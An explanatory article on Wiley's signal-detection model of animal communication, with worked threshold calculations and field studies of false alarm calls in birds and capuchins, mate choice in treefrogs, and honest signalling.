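# Wiley's signal-detection model of animal communication and adaptive gullibility

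## How the model weighs a receiver's two kinds of error

R. Haven Wiley's signal-detection model is a theory of how an animal should respond to signals that it cannot reliably tell apart from everything else it senses. Wiley, a biologist at the University of North Carolina who worked mainly on bird song, studied how natural selection would shape these responses, using the mathematics of signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people detect faint sounds and lights. His central result is that an animal in noise always makes some mistakes, either missing genuine signals or reacting to worthless ones, and that at any given level of noise it can make fewer of one kind only by making more of the other. When missing a genuine signal is far worse than reacting to a worthless one, the best-adapted animal reacts readily and others often fool it, which Wiley named adaptive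 gullibility. In the opposite case, it is choosy and misses good signals, which he named adaptive fastidiousness.

Wiley's model explains why animals respond to signals even though some are deceptive. Students of animal behavior once assumed that animals signal honestly. In *Do Mine Ears Deceive Me?*, Wiley recalls that evolutionary biology challenged this assumption several decades ago, because selection spreads the genes of signalers that provoke useful responses, whatever those responses do to the receiver. In his example, the song of a male hooded warbler might have evolved to make females mate even when mating is against their interest. But then females should stop listening. *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size* asks why receivers attend to signals that carry little reliable information and, if receivers see through the deception, why signalers continue to spend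 effort on it.

Wiley starts from the receiver, whereas the handicap principle, one prevalent explanation, rests on what a signal costs the signaler. The definitions and steps that follow come from Wiley (2013), *Signal Detection, Noise, and the Evolution of Communication*, which restates the argument he published in a 1994 chapter.

### Signals, receivers and noise

Wiley defines a signal as any event that influences a receiver's behavior without supplying all the power for that behavior. If someone shouts and you jump out of the way of danger, the shout is a signal because your own muscles did the work, whereas a push that moved you would not be communication. The sound of the danger itself also counts as a signal, although nobody meant it as a warning. Many biologists would call that sound a cue and use "signal" more narrowly. Blumstein (2016), in a review of Wiley's book *Noise Matters*,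 called the definition nontraditional but logically cohesive. It suits the model because the receiver has the same problem whether it hears a shout or the danger itself.

A receiver detects a signal, distinguishes it from other events and powers a response. In an animal, sense organs, connecting neurons and muscles usually do this. The response can be invisible, such as a change in memory. Because the signal is too weak to force a response, the response depends on the receiver's own mechanisms, which selection shapes for the receiver's benefit. This limits a signaler's ability to manipulate the receiver.

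Noise is anything that affects the receiver's senses other than the signal of interest, such as wind or the chorus of other species. The theory includes deception by counting deceptive imitations as noise too. For a bird listening for warnings of hawks, a rival's warning call is noise when there is no hawk nearby. Wind and deceit have different causes, but they pose the same problem for the receiver because both produce input that resembles the signal when the signal is absent.

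Whenever a receiver samples its senses, then, the signal is either present or absent, and the receiver either responds or does not. That makes four outcomes. An example in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* is a commuter who looks out of the window each morning, drives if the sky looks like rain and otherwise cycles. Driving on a day when it rains is a correct detection. Cycling on such a day is a missed detection. If the day stays dry, driving was a false alarm and cycling was a correct rejection. A territorial bird commits a false alarm when it attacks a neighbor that has stayed on its own side of the boundary. (A false alarm in this sense is something a receiver does. A false alarm *call* is a signal, and a signaler produces it.)

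Two of the four outcomes count as errors only relative to a goal, which Wiley takes from evolution. A response is an error if it makes the receiver less likely to survive or reproduce, and Wiley measures the harm by the resulting change in the spread of the genes behind the receiver's way of responding. This puts a lost meal, a good mating and a death on a single scale, so they can all enter the same calculation.

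### Why fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other

In a simple example, the receiver's evidence is the activity of a single sensory neuron tuned to a tone of one pitch. When the right kind of signaler sounds the tone, the neuron usually fires strongly, but the strength differs each time because the conditions of sending and receiving vary. Without the signal, the neuron still fires a little, and occasionally another sound at the same pitch makes it fire strongly. A graph of how often each level of activity occurs has two humps, one for noise alone and one, farther to the right, for signal and noise together. Where the humps overlap, the receiver can't tell from the level of activity alone whether the signal was present.

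The simplest decision rule is a threshold. The receiver responds if the activity exceeds it and otherwise does nothing. The same threshold cuts both humps. The part of the signal hump to the right of the cut gives the chance of a correct detection when a signal is present, and the part to the left gives the chance of a missed detection. The noise hump divides in the same way into false alarms on the right and correct rejections on the left. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer, because less of the noise hump lies beyond it, but the receiver misses more signals, because more of the signal hump lies short of it. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. Engineers know the same trade-off in electronic receivers as one between sensitivity and selectivity.

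An animal can use a more sophisticated rule, such as combining the responses of many neurons or attending to the pattern of a whole song, but Wiley argues that it still faces the trade-off in whatever overlap remains between the humps. Moving the humps apart reduces both errors at once. The distance between their centers, in standard deviations, is the signal's detectability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". Signalers can raise it, as *Anolis* lizards do when they make their display movements faster in windy conditions so that the display stands out from the moving vegetation. Receivers can raise it with senses better matched to the signal.

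The theory is useful largely because it keeps d′ and the threshold separate. A female that ignores a male's song may be unable to pick it out, or she may hear it well but demand more before responding, and her behavior looks the same in both cases.

The receiver cannot see the two humps. When it decides, it knows only whether the evidence passed the threshold, so for the receiver the world has two states. Only what Wiley calls a "privileged observer", someone with a special vantage or special equipment who studies signaler and receiver together, can see all four outcomes. A biologist who reports that a call deceived a bird is speaking from that position. When the bird fled, it could not tell this flight from one that would have saved its life. Wiley adds, without developing the point, that the observer faces the same limit, since any conclusion about what really happened also rests on evidence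 that either suffices or does not.

### The best threshold

Since every threshold produces errors, the receiver's problem is to find the one that pays best. Wiley takes the measure from decision theory: multiply the payoff of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the expected utility. Written out for the four outcomes, with CD for correct detection, MD for missed detection, FA for false alarm and CR for correct rejection, it is

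E(U) = p × [P(CD) × U_CD + P(MD) × U_MD] + (1 − p) × [P(FA) × U_FA + P(CR) × U_CR]

Here p is the share of occasions with a genuine signal, and each U is the payoff of one outcome. P(CD) and P(MD) are the chances of responding and of not responding when the signal is present, so they add up to 1. P(FA) and P(CR) are the corresponding chances when the signal is absent, and they also add up to 1. The threshold determines all four probabilities, although it does not appear in the formula.

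The 2013 chapter gives the sum in general form and refers to the 1994 chapter for the way to calculate the best threshold. The formula below is the standard one from signal detection theory, of which Green and Swets's 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* is the classic statement. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, derives it in a few steps. Consider one particular level of evidence, x. Responding pays better than holding back if

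P(signal | x) × (U_CD − U_MD) > P(no signal | x) × (U_CR − U_FA)

where P(signal | x) is the probability that a signal is present, given that evidence. Bayes' rule makes each of these probabilities proportional to the height of the matching hump at x, multiplied by how common that situation is to begin with. After rearrangement, the receiver should respond wherever the height of the signal hump divided by the height of the noise hump exceeds

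β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(U_CR − U_FA) / (U_CD − U_MD)]

The ratio of the two heights is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such evidence occurs with a signal than without one. The receiver should respond when this ratio reaches β. The first factor in β is the odds against a signal, so the receiver needs stronger evidence when signals are rare. The second factor is what the receiver loses by responding when there is no signal, divided by what it loses by failing to respond when there is one. If missed detections are the more harmful error, β is lower and weaker evidence is enough.

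Suppose that both humps are normal curves of equal width, with the noise hump centered on 0 and the signal hump on d′. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio at x is then d′x − d′²/2. Set this equal to ln(β), solve for x, and the best threshold is

d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The first term is the point halfway between the humps, where the two curves cross. The second term moves the threshold to the left of that point if β is below 1, because ln(β) is then negative, and to the right if β is above 1. Because d′ divides ln(β), the shift is larger for signals that are hard to detect, so a receiver with poor evidence has to rely more on the stakes and on how common the signal is.

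Rarity and stakes can favor different thresholds. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener. Bombs are extremely rare, which favors a high threshold, but missing one is a catastrophe, which favors a low one. He adds that people seem ill-equipped to find the best threshold when one of the two situations is much more common than the other.

The table uses invented numbers for the commuter to illustrate how far the threshold can move. It rains on one morning in four. A dry ride is worth 4 points and driving is worth 0 in any weather, so a needless drive forfeits 4 points. A wet ride loses 4 points for a commuter who hardly minds, 12 for one who does, and 36 for one with a laptop in an open basket. The table gives the best threshold for each commuter, first for a sky that is hard to read (d′ = 1) and then for one that is easier to read (d′ = 2). Missed detections are a percentage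 of rainy mornings, and false alarms are a percentage of dry ones.

| Cost of a wet ride | β | Threshold, d′ = 1 | Missed detections | False alarms | Threshold, d′ = 2 | Missed detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.60 | 73% | 5% | 1.55 | 33% | 6% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.50 | 31% | 31% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 36 | 1/3 | −0.60 | 5% | 73% | 0.45 | 6% | 33% |

The commuter with the laptop and the hard-to-read sky drives on nearly three out of four dry mornings. No other threshold does better than this one's average of 0.33 points a morning, though the false alarms look like poor judgment to a neighbor who checks the weather afterwards. A threshold halfway between the peaks of the two distributions would produce far fewer false alarms but lose an average of 0.70 points a morning, which is worse than the 0 points from always driving without looking at the sky.

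The formula also does much to explain why receivers respond to signalers that may be manipulating them. If deceivers imitated the genuine signal perfectly, d′ would be zero. Every level of evidence would then be equally likely with and without a genuine signal, so the likelihood ratio would always be 1 and the receiver could only respond every time or never. Responding every time is better whenever β is below 1. With stakes of 36 against 4, that holds as long as more than one in ten apparent signals is genuine. A receiver can therefore do best by responding even when most apparent signals are false, which allows deceivers to benefit.

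The expression for the threshold, d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, assumes that the signal and noise humps are equally wide. Wiley notes that the signal hump would often be wider, because the signal varies. The expression then fails, although the rule about β still holds. Holen and Sherratt (2021), in *Coping with Danger and Deception*, discuss a more basic recent criticism: the popular version of the model, which maximizes the payoff of each encounter separately, is too simple and leads to wrong predictions. One encounter can affect the next. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, which models how animals use other species' warnings, first treats each payoff as a fixed change in lifetime fitness. It then relaxes this assumption, because fleeing uses energy and an animal with depleted reserves may be unable to flee again.

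### From one receiver to an equilibrium

The values of p and d′, treated as fixed so far, can change over evolutionary time because signalers adapt to receivers. Receivers that respond readily give deceivers more opportunity. As deceivers become more common, a smaller share of signals is genuine, which raises β and therefore the best threshold.

Wiley had part of this idea early. He later cited his 1983 chapter, "The Evolution of Communication: Information and Manipulation", for the point that the receiver's payoffs and the mix of honest and deceptive signals together limit the evolution of deception. His 1994 chapter, "Errors, Exaggeration, and Deception in Animal Communication", introduced the terms adaptive gullibility and adaptive fastidiousness. His long 2006 review, "Signal Detection and Animal Communication", also covered the laboratory evidence from psychology.

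Wiley then considered how signalers and receivers evolve together in two 2013 publications. In the chapter that restates the model, he proposes that the two sides reach what he calls a signal-detection balance. As a signal becomes easier to detect, each further improvement prevents fewer errors, while the costs of exaggerating the signal keep rising. Evolution therefore stops short of perfect signals and perfect receivers, and the errors that remain leave some room for deception. The Wiley Lab's news page describes the other publication, a paper in the journal *Behaviour*, as his mathematical analysis of this equilibrium.

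Wiley's 2015 book *Noise Matters* combined signal detection with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In Blumstein's summary, at the joint equilibrium the signaler could not do better with a different signal, nor the receiver with a different threshold. Wiley's 2023 book, *Noise in the Evolution of Communication and Thought*, extends the argument to language, consciousness and free will. In *Communication in Noise Is the Window on Cognition*, Wiley (2024) argues that because noise is inevitable, all organisms are decision makers.

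Measurement has lagged behind theory. Blumstein, who admired the 2015 book but found its central mathematical chapter "tough going", hoped the book would lead researchers to replace the letters in the models with measured values. The fitness value of a missed detection is hard to measure in a wild animal. In his 2013 chapter, Wiley argues instead from limiting cases, in which one of the two errors is so clearly worse than the other that the direction of the best threshold is clear without measuring any of the payoffs.

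## False alarm calls: when being deceived costs less than missing a predator

Many birds and mammals call when they notice a predator, and nearby animals flee. A caller can exploit this by calling when there is no predator and taking the food the others leave behind. A New York Times article on animal deception (2006) uses shrikes to explain why the trick should not last: birds that fall for false calls eat less and hatch fewer young, so if false calls become common, natural selection should favor birds that ignore them.

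In his chapter for Brumm's *Animal Communication and Noise* (2013), Wiley argues that this reasoning counts only one of the receiver's two errors. A bird that flees from a false call usually loses a little energy and time, whereas one that ignores a genuine call is more exposed to a predator. If predators are a fairly frequent danger, missed detections can outweigh everything else in the expected utility, resulting in adaptive gullibility. More skeptical birds would keep more of their food, but predators would kill more of them.

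### A worked example

The payoffs here are illustrative. Fleeing has a payoff of −1, which accounts for the energy used, the lost feeding time and any food the caller takes. Ignoring a real predator has a payoff of −100, and staying put when there is none has a payoff of 0. The variable p is the share of the calls a receiver hears that are genuine.

Suppose first that true and false calls sound identical. A bird that flees from every call loses 1 unit per call, and a bird that ignores every call loses an average of 100 × p units. Fleeing is therefore better as long as p, the proportion of calls that are genuine, is above 1%. A bird that heard 49 false calls for every genuine one would still do best to flee every time.

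Now suppose genuine and false calls differ somewhat, with d′ = 2, and 20% are genuine. The odds against a genuine call are 4 to 1. Fleeing from a false call is 1 unit worse than staying put, and ignoring a genuine call is 99 units worse than fleeing, so β is 4 × 1/99, or about 0.04. The threshold is therefore 1 + ln(0.04)/2, or about −0.60. The average false call produces evidence of 0, so the receiver flees even from calls that are slightly less convincing than the average false one. It misses about 0.5% of genuine calls and flees from about 73% of false ones.

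This gullible receiver misjudges 58% of the calls it hears. A receiver with a threshold of about 1.7 would make the fewest errors, misjudging only 11% of calls. But it would miss 38% of the genuine calls, and its average loss would be 7.75 per call, compared with 0.87 for the gullible receiver.

Whether a receiver counts as gullible depends on how the signal is defined. Wiley's examples include dominant males whose rivals, called satellites, sneak matings and often look like females. A dominant male that chases off every suspicious visitor also drives away some females. Driving away a female is a missed detection if the signal is a female, but a false alarm if the signal is a rival. A male that tolerates doubtful visitors is therefore gullible under the first definition and fastidious under the second, even though his behavior and its payoffs are the same. Wiley switches between the two definitions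 within a few sentences, so the alarm calls are the clearer example.

### How much deception receivers will tolerate

The table shows how far the best threshold rises as false calls multiply, with the payoffs and d′ = 2 from the worked example.

| False calls per genuine call | Share of calls that are genuine | β | Best threshold | Genuine calls missed | False calls that make the receiver flee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
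| 4 | 20% | 0.04 | −0.60 | 0.5% | 73% |
| 19 | 5% | 0.19 | 0.17 | 3% | 43% |
| 99 | 1% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 10.1 | 2.16 | 56% | 2% |

Deceivers thus make their own false calls less effective. If true and false calls sound identical, receivers switch abruptly at 1% from always fleeing to never fleeing. If the calls differ, receivers gradually respond to fewer of them but still flee from the most convincing ones.

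This is a limit on how much deception receivers will tolerate. How much occurs also depends on what the signaler gains and loses. Suppose that a caller gains 1 whenever the receiver flees and loses 0.25 on every call. False calls are then worthwhile until their chance of working falls to 25%. If receivers use their best threshold, that happens at about 52 false calls per genuine one. If the caller instead loses 0.6 on every call, false calls stop being worthwhile at about 8 per genuine one, although the receivers' payoffs are the same. Both figures assume that deceivers have unlimited opportunities, but a false call is useful only when there is something to take and a competitor in the way.

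### What the field studies measured

The best-known case comes from mixed-species bird flocks in the Amazon. In *Birds that ‘cry wolf’*, Munn (1986) studied two species that act as sentinels, calling when bird-eating hawks approach. The white-winged shrike-tanager leads flocks in the canopy, and the bluish-slate antshrike leads flocks in the understory. Both eat mostly insects that the rest of the flock flushes out, so a sentinel often chases the same insect as another bird. Munn's observations suggested that the sentinels also gave the hawk call when there was no hawk, which distracted their competitors and improved their own chances of catching the insect.

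Accounts of how often this happened do not obviously agree. *Deception Among Birds* (2021), a blog post about a book, gives a figure of about 15 percent of the time for both species and suggests that the flock would stop accepting the calls if the figure were much higher. With the illustrative payoffs above, a flock would accept far more deception than that, so a figure of 15 percent would have to be explained by the caller's own costs and benefits or by a much smaller difference between the costs of being deceived and of missing a predator. Wheeler (2009), in *Monkeys crying wolf?*, cites Munn's work and a study of great tits as evidence that false calls can outnumber genuine ones and still regularly make listeners react.

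Anders Møller ran the great tit study, published in 1988, under experimental conditions. According to Wheeler, the birds successfully used false calls to distract competitors at food. A bird called when its companions were of similar or higher rank, but not when they were all subordinates, which it could drive off with a threat. False calls were also more common when the food was in clumps that a dominant bird could easily defend. This suggests that the birds called when they had no easier way to reach the food. In a 1990 paper, Møller reported that male barn swallows frequently gave false alarm calls, apparently to guard their mates. A male whose call interrupts a rival's mating may protect his own paternity.

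Munn's and Møller's studies are evidence that deceiving a competitor can benefit the deceiver, but they do not measure the harm to the receiver from both of its possible errors. Wheeler had to infer these losses to explain why the birds kept responding. He thought a deceived bird probably lost a little food, whereas one that ignored a real threat might die. It was also unclear how well a listener could tell false calls from real ones. According to *Assessing false alarm calls by a drongo* (2010), researchers had rarely studied false calls of the kind Munn proposed and had not analyzed their sounds in detail.

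Wheeler ran a field experiment on a group of 23 to 28 wild tufted capuchin monkeys in Iguazú National Park, Argentina. He hung wooden platforms from branches, put pieces of banana on them and varied the number of platforms and the amount of fruit. Over 321 trials, he and other observers made 499 observations, each of one monkey until the bananas were gone. They listened for the "hiccup" call, which capuchins give in response to cats and snakes. Wheeler counted a bout of hiccups as deceptive only if it was rapid, there was no sign of a threat, no other monkey had given an alarm call in the previous minute and the caller was not under attack.

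Twenty-five bouts met these conditions, and subordinate monkeys gave 24 of them. The callers were within two meters of a platform in 20 cases, although they spent only about 43% of their time that close. Most callers gave false calls more often when the food was on one to three platforms, where dominant monkeys could monopolize it. Contrary to Wheeler's prediction, scarcer food did not lead to more false calls. At least one neighbor fled in 10 of the 25 cases, and in 7 of those the caller probably got more to eat. The caller need not have intended to deceive. It might have learned that food follows a call, or it might call because being shut out of a rich feeding site is stressful.

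The experiment showed that the calls sometimes work, but it did not measure how much either error harms the listener. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, came closer to measuring how well listeners can tell false calls from genuine ones. They compared the sounds of hiccup calls that monkeys gave to predators, during attacks by other monkeys, and spontaneously while competing for food. One statistical test sorted the calls into these three contexts slightly better than chance. Once they allowed for differences between individual callers, it was right 37% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 33% expected by chance. They then played recordings to monkeys that were not competing for food. The monkeys looked around or fled in 11 of 12 trials with false calls and 10 of 12 with genuine ones,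 so listeners apparently can't learn much from the sound alone.

Yet in earlier work at the platforms, capuchins had ignored 70.5% of hiccups. They seem to respond according to the situation, and the formula for β allows two reasons. Calls at a platform are less likely to be genuine, which raises the first factor, and leaving a platform means losing bananas, which raises the second. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt would count only the first reason as a defense against deception. They suggest testing the monkeys with "barks", which capuchins give for hawks and other aerial threats and are not known to use deceptively. If monkeys at the platforms also ignored barks, disbelief in hiccups could not be the whole explanation.

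Wheeler's counts also allow a rough check on the illustrative costs. The monkeys he followed gave 4 urgent bouts of hiccups to possible predators and 25 deceptive ones, so about 14% of these calls were genuine. If true and false calls sound identical, fleeing is the better choice whenever missing a predator costs more than about seven times as much as leaving the platform. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the monkeys would have fled every time. Four calls are too few for a firm estimate, and the calculation leaves out bouts that followed an attack or another monkey's alarm. Still, the result suggests either that the ratio is much lower beside a pile of bananas or that the monkeys have choices other than fleeing and staying. Capuchins can also stop and look. Their responses at the platforms differed from those elsewhere mainly in how often they fled, not in how often they looked. Looking costs little,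 makes staying safer and does not require leaving the food, so a receiver that can look has less reason to be gullible.

### When several kinds of listener hear the call

Jonathan Rowell, Stephen Ellner and H. Kern Reeve proposed another explanation for persistent deception in *The American Naturalist* in 2006. Earlier models had one signaler and one receiver, but they added a second receiver because real signals are rarely private and a signaler may have a different relationship with each listener. The signaler can be honest or dishonest, and the receivers can treat the signal as either. The New York Times reports that honesty and deception could coexist stably in the model, and that receivers continued to believe signals that were sometimes false.

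The application to green frogs shows why a second listener matters. A male's mating call attracts females, but also males that try to intercept them. A caller that always courted whatever approached might lose females to these males. By sometimes attacking instead, he drives off some of these rivals but occasionally attacks a potential mate. Females still do better to trust the call than to ignore it. The caller deceives them because of the other males listening, whereas a bird that gives a false hawk call profits directly from the animal it deceives.

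This model and Wiley's are mostly compatible. Rowell's explanation of bluffing and adaptive gullibility both depend on a receiver being harmed more by ignoring an honest signal than by believing a deceptive one. Some small green frogs lower the pitch of their croaks, which makes them sound large. A challenger that ignores a deep croak may end up fighting a male that really is large, and Rowell said that the challenger "isn't willing to take that gamble". Wiley's calculation shows why a receiver keeps responding at a given frequency of deception. A model with several listeners helps explain how that frequency arises, because the audience affects what the signaler gains from lying.

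If true and false alarm calls sound identical and 5% are genuine, a listener that would lose 100 by ignoring a predator should flee, because fleeing is its better choice whenever more than 1% of calls are genuine. A less vulnerable listener that would lose only 10 should stay, because its threshold is 10%. A false call would therefore drive away only the more vulnerable competitor, so whether it is worth giving depends on which listener is at the food.

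An experiment could still distinguish between the explanations. In Wiley's model, deception can persist with only one kind of listener if missed detections are harmful enough. If a mixed audience sustains deception in some species, removing one kind of listener should make signalers more honest, even when the consequences of errors stay the same for the remaining listeners. Reeve cautioned in 2006 that the model still needed detailed experimental tests.

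### Callers that make honest mistakes

A false alarm call can be an honest mistake, since a caller may take a harmless bird for a hawk. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (2023), by Cameron Rouse Turner, Matt Spike and Robert Magrath, models a species that calls when it detects a predator and a second species that overhears. The caller's best threshold follows the same formula as the receiver's, but the model splits the formula into two parts, one for accuracy and one for gullibility. With the numbers from the worked example, the first part sets the threshold at about 1.7, where errors are fewest. The second lowers it by about 2.3 because the errors differ in cost. The size of this shift depends on the caller's relative vulnerability, which is the benefit of escaping a predator divided by the cost of an unnecessary flight.

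An eavesdropper gains most from a caller that is as vulnerable as itself, because such a caller balances false alarms against missed predators in the way that suits them both. A more vulnerable caller gives too many false alarms for the eavesdropper, and a less vulnerable one misses too many predators. Hornbills, for example, respond to monkeys' alarm calls for crowned eagles, which also hunt hornbills, but not to their calls for leopards, which rarely do. The most useful calls can still be less reliable overall, since a vulnerable caller gives many false alarms to avoid missing a few predators.

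If a listener can't tell these honest mistakes from lies, both lower p equally, so the limit of 99 false calls per genuine one in the worked example includes both. Listeners in a species whose callers startle easily will therefore tolerate fewer deceptive calls before they stop responding. The model also includes what the listener can detect for itself. A call is worth less to an animal that would have noticed the predator anyway, which fits the suggestion that capuchins able to look around have less need to flee.

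More predators are usually predicted to favor a lower threshold, but very frequent danger can reverse this because an animal that kept fleeing would run down its reserves. When *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* takes this into account, callers become more selective at high levels of predation and eavesdroppers respond to fewer calls. Frequent false calls could plausibly do the same, since a needless flight also uses energy. The cost of fleeing would then rise with each flight instead of staying at 1, and receivers would start ignoring calls well before 99 in 100 were false.

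## Mate choice: when accepting a bad signal costs more than missing a good one

A bird that flees from a false hawk call can soon return to feeding, but a female that mates with the wrong male may waste a whole clutch of eggs. In his chapter in Brumm's volume, Wiley points out that females of most species choose a mate infrequently, so mating with a male of low quality, with poor resources or of another species can greatly reduce the spread of a female's genes. Passing over a good male often means only a longer search. Because accepting an unsuitable male, a false alarm, is the more harmful error, the best threshold is high, which is adaptive fastidiousness. A privileged observer, who knows which males are suitable, would call such a female choosy or coy because she rejects many suitable males.

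### A worked example

Suppose that 20% of the males a female meets are suitable and that d′ = 2. The main alarm-call example used the same values, so only the payoffs differ. The payoffs are again illustrative: +10 for accepting a suitable male, −20 for accepting an unsuitable one, and −1 for rejecting either, because she must keep searching.

Accepting an unsuitable male is 19 units worse than rejecting him, and rejecting a suitable one is 11 units worse than accepting him. β is therefore 4 × 19/11, or about 6.9, and the best threshold is 1 + ln(6.9)/2, or about 1.97, compared with −0.60 for the alarm calls.

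With this threshold, the female accepts about 2.5% of unsuitable males and rejects 49% of suitable ones. Her average payoff is −0.24 per male. If she set her threshold halfway between the humps, she would reject only 16% of suitable males but also accept 16% of unsuitable ones. Her average payoff would then be −1.56, which is worse than the −1 she would get by rejecting every male.

Most of the female's choosiness comes from the scarcity of suitable males. If accepting an unsuitable male and rejecting a suitable one were equally harmful, her best threshold would still be 1.69, and she would reject 38% of suitable males. So a biologist who sees a female reject suitable males can't conclude from this alone that mating with unsuitable ones is especially harmful.

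The example also treats each male separately, although a female that rejects one male has to judge the next. If she keeps searching until she accepts a male, her loss from a rejection is greater than 1, because more rejections and mistakes may follow. Her best threshold then falls slightly, to about 1.84.

A bad mating often harms a male's reproduction less than a female's, because the number of eggs she can mature limits hers, while his often depends on how many matings he gets. Wiley and Poston argued in 1996 that this difference explains why females, but not males, evolved to be choosy in many species. If a bad mating in the example had a payoff of −2 instead of −20, the best threshold would be about 0.49, and a male using it would accept 31% of unsuitable partners and miss only 7% of suitable ones.

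(One later passage in Wiley's chapter links high thresholds to costly missed detections. This appears to be a slip, because his main discussion of choosy females names costly false alarms, as the formula requires.)

### What female frogs can tell apart in a chorus

Frogs are a good test of the model because a female has to judge a male's call against the noise of all the others. Wollerman and Wiley (2002), in *Possibilities for error during communication by neotropical frogs*, studied the treefrog *Hyla ebraccata*, which breeds in large, noisy choruses in Costa Rica. They give longer searches and a greater risk of mismating as examples of the harm a female's errors cause. Earlier, Wollerman (1999), in *Acoustic interference limits call detection in a Neotropical frog Hyla ebraccata*, had tested detection alone by offering females a choice between chorus noise and chorus noise with a synthesized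 call added.

In a second 2002 paper, which Wiley summarizes in his 2013 chapter, he and Wollerman tested whether females could also tell two calls apart. One speaker played calls at the population's average pitch, and another played calls two standard deviations lower. In quiet conditions, with the calls more than 25 decibels above the background, females reliably preferred the lower pitch. This preference disappeared when chorus noise left the calls only 6 or 9 decibels above the background, although females could still detect a single male's calls in chorus noise.

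This supports a prediction of signal detection theory that discrimination, telling two signals apart, needs a clearer signal than detection does. A receiver that must respond differently to two signals faces three situations (one signal, the other, or neither) and has three possible responses, so there are nine possible outcomes instead of the four in detection. Similarly, people can detect a single known word in noise that is too loud for them to tell two words apart.

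The experiment did not test whether the females' thresholds were optimal. A choice between two speakers shows which call a female prefers, but not how good a call must be for her to accept it on its own. To calculate her best threshold, the researchers would also have needed to know the share of suitable males and the payoffs of all four outcomes.

Noise can affect those payoffs too. Female green treefrogs approach a male's call only if it is at least 3 decibels above the chorus, and a call fades to that level within about a meter. Even in the densest part of a chorus, a female is within that distance of only two or three males. To compare more males, she has to move, which exposes her to snakes and other predators. If this raised the penalty for each rejection in the worked example from 1 to 5, her best threshold would fall from 1.97 to 1.69. A noisy chorus could therefore make females less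 choosy even if they heard each nearby male just as well.

### Exaggeration and the signal-detection balance

A choosy female in the worked example rejects nearly half of all suitable males, so suitable males benefit from making their signals stand out. Wiley argues that this is why high thresholds favor exaggerated signals. The table shows what a suitable male gains as his signal becomes more detectable, if the female always uses her best threshold and the payoffs stay the same.

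| d′ | Best threshold | Suitable males accepted | Unsuitable males accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.43 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1.97 | 51% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.14 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2.48 | 94% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 2.89 | 98% | 0.2% |

Raising d′ from 2 to 3 improves a suitable male's chances by 29 percentage points, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds fewer than 5. The female also gains less from each further increase, because she has few errors left to avoid.

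If stronger signals reduce a male's payoff, exaggeration stops before the errors disappear. Suppose each unit of d′ reduces a suitable male's payoff by the equivalent of a tenth of a mating. Then neither side can gain by changing when d′ is about 4.2 and the female's threshold is about 2.6. She still rejects about 5% of suitable males and accepts about 0.5% of unsuitable ones. If each unit reduces his payoff by twice as much, d′ settles at about 3.5 and she rejects 12% of suitable males.

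This is a simple version of the signal-detection balance, which Wiley analyzed in his 2013 *Behaviour* paper, *A receiver-signaler equilibrium in the evolution of communication in noise*. He later posted a corrected version.

Several field studies that Wiley cites in Brumm's volume connect the form of signals to how well receivers can detect them. Great tit nestlings whose mouth markings were easier to see in a dim nest cavity gained more weight. Detectability predicted the parents' response better than mouth redness did, although redness might indicate how well fed a chick is. In some lakes in British Columbia, tannin-stained water masks red. Male sticklebacks there have lost their red markings, and females have lost their preference for red males and their sensitivity to red light.

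More noise does not always lead to more exaggeration. In the stickleback example, if noise raised the cost of each unit of d′ to three-tenths of a mating, a suitable male would do better to give up signaling. High thresholds do not always go with stronger signals either. Among stickleback populations, males are redder where females have lower thresholds for responding to red. Wiley expects the opposite within a population, where females with higher thresholds should tend to mate with redder males.

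### Which costs keep signals honest

The balance in the example holds only if unsuitable males don't exaggerate too. If they could raise their signals as easily as suitable males, they would, and females could no longer tell the two apart. Because only one male in five is suitable, a female would then do best to reject them all.

The handicap principle is the best-known explanation of what stops poor signalers from exaggerating. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a signal is believable because it is wasteful. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, compares this to conspicuous consumption, which only the rich can afford. Many theorists doubted the idea until Alan Grafen's 1990 mathematical model showed it could work. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, explains the principle's modern form, in which a signal of a given strength is a greater burden for signalers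 that the receiver should reject, so better signalers signal more strongly.

Wiley agrees that costs can keep signals honest. His 2013 chapter includes a graph, based on his 2000 and 2013 papers, in which a male's fitness is his survival multiplied by his fecundity. Stronger signals reduce survival but attract more females. Females respond only to the signal, so males that signal equally have equal fecundity. If better males survive better, they reach their highest fitness at a stronger signal, so the signal reliably indicates quality. Wiley says this holds unless the survival curves of good and poor males cross. It also fails if signaling reduces every male's survival by the same percentage, because all males then do best at the same signal strength.

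The formal models show that an honest signal must have some cost, but Wiley objects that they do not show that the receiver benefits more as the cost rises. Any level of cost can separate males that differ in their ability to bear it, and presumably every signal costs something. The models therefore do not explain why a male sage grouse needs enormous inflatable sacs instead of a modest signal. Wiley adds that sexual selection alone does not explain this either. It explains why preferences and traits can evolve quickly together, but females could in principle just as well come to prefer smaller traits.

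When Wiley wrote in 2013, many studies had found that preferred traits are costly, and some had found that females benefit from choosing males that have them. He knew of no evidence from nature, however, that a female's benefit increases with the size of her partner's trait. In his view, signals should become only as costly as they need to be for receivers to detect or discriminate them, so noise explains exaggerated signals better than waste does.

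Costly-signaling theorists have since accepted part of this objection. Chisausky and colleagues agree that honest signalers need not bear any cost, because the cost they would incur by deceiving is enough to keep them honest. In *Polistes* paper wasps, for example, broken facial markings indicate fighting ability and probably take very little to produce. Weak wasps with these markings suffer more aggression from others, which deters cheating. Grafen's model predicted that signalers bear substantial costs because of the particular cost function he chose.

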